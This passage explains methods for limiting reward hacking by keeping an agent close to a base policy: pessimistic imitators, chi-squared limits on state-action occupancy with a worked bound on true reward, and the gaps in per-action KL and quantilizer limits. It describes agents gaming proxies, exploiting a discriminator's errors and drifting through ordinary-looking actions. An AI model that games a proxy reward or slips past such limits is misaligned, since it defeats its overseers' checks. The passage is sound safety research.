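In the earlier example, people choose an option one time in ten, so 20 such choices in a row have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. If the situation is new and the imitator assigns a 5% weight to the hypothesis that people always choose the option there, the probability of those 20 choices is at least 1 in 20.

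*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes a pessimistic imitator as a remedy, based on a method that Cohen and colleagues developed in 2022. In outline, the imitator keeps the hypotheses with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. In the robot example, these probabilities add up to 40%, so the imitator asks a person for help in the remaining 60% of cases.

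A parameter α controls how much weight a hypothesis needs for the imitator to keep it. According to one theorem in the paper, if α is small enough, a KL limit relative to the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the trusted person. If the imitator has kept the correct hypothesis, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so the KL divergence from the imitator can't understate how far the agent departs from the person's behaviour. The paper describes this principle as "Don't do anything I might never do".

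However, the agent may need human help indefinitely. If two plausible hypotheses have no actions in common, the pessimistic imitator gives every action a probability of zero. Every policy is then infinitely far from the imitator, and the agent can't act without asking for help. This is most likely to happen in new situations, so the agent may have little independence on tasks that call for unusual plans.

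### Limiting the states an agent visits

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different measure of departure in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They compare how often each policy visits a state and takes a given action there. The distribution of these visits is called the occupancy measure, written μ. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)²/μ_base,

where the sum covers every combination of state and action. Dividing by μ_base makes frequent visits to a rare state very expensive. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 10¹², compared with a KL divergence of 0.04.

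They assume that the proxy, the reward the agent optimises, has a correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy's. They prove that limiting the chi-squared divergence from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

The bound follows in a few steps. Let P be the proxy and T the true reward, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the base policy. With a correlation of r, we can write

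P = rT + √(1 − r²) · E,

where E is the part of the proxy that has no correlation with the true reward. E has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of E by at most √χ². The rest of the rise in P must come from T, so for a positive r

average of T ≥ (average of P − √(1 − r²) · √χ²)/r.

Suppose a new policy raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations with χ² = 1. If the correlation is r = 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If r = 0.3, the lower bound is −0.18, so the true reward might have fallen. A weakly correlated proxy therefore needs a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the penalty's strength as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy.

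Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in several environments where the proxy was known to be open to reward hacking. They trained a discriminator network to estimate how far the agent's visits had shifted from the base policy's. In every environment, limiting this shift gave a higher true reward than the usual method of limiting the choice of actions in each state. In some environments, it was hard to find a limit on actions that prevented hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement.

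Designers need an estimate of r to use this guarantee elsewhere, but if they could measure the true reward accurately, they might not need a proxy. The guarantee also holds only for the exact divergence, which the discriminator approximates, so an agent might exploit the discriminator's errors.

### Ordinary actions with an extraordinary result

Limiting visits can also catch typical actions that add up to an unusual trajectory, the weakness noted earlier in DSRL. For example, an agent that moves one step left or right at random, with equal probability, is usually within about 100 steps of its starting point after 10,000 moves. If it instead moves right 55% of the time, each choice has a KL divergence of only 0.005 from ordinary behaviour, and an observer would need hundreds of moves to notice the change. Yet after 10,000 moves the agent ends up about 1,000 steps to the right, ten standard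 deviations from the usual result.

A limit of 0.01 per move would not catch this, but the total KL divergence over all 10,000 moves is 50, so a limit on the whole trajectory would. A limit on visits to distant positions would also catch it.

Quantilizers have the same difficulty. If an agent draws each of 20 actions from the better half of ordinary choices, no single action becomes more than twice as likely, but the whole sequence can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to complete plans would keep the factor at two, but the base policy would then have to model whole plans accurately.

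Some harmful results don't appear in any one agent's trajectory. Suppose 100 traders each sell on one day in ten, independently of each other, and a company replaces them with copies of one agent that also sells on one day in ten. Each copy matches the base policy exactly, so its KL divergence is zero. But if all the copies respond to the same signal, they all sell on the same day. The chance of all 100 selling on any given day rises from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 10, and a limit on each agent's divergence from the base policy would not prevent this.
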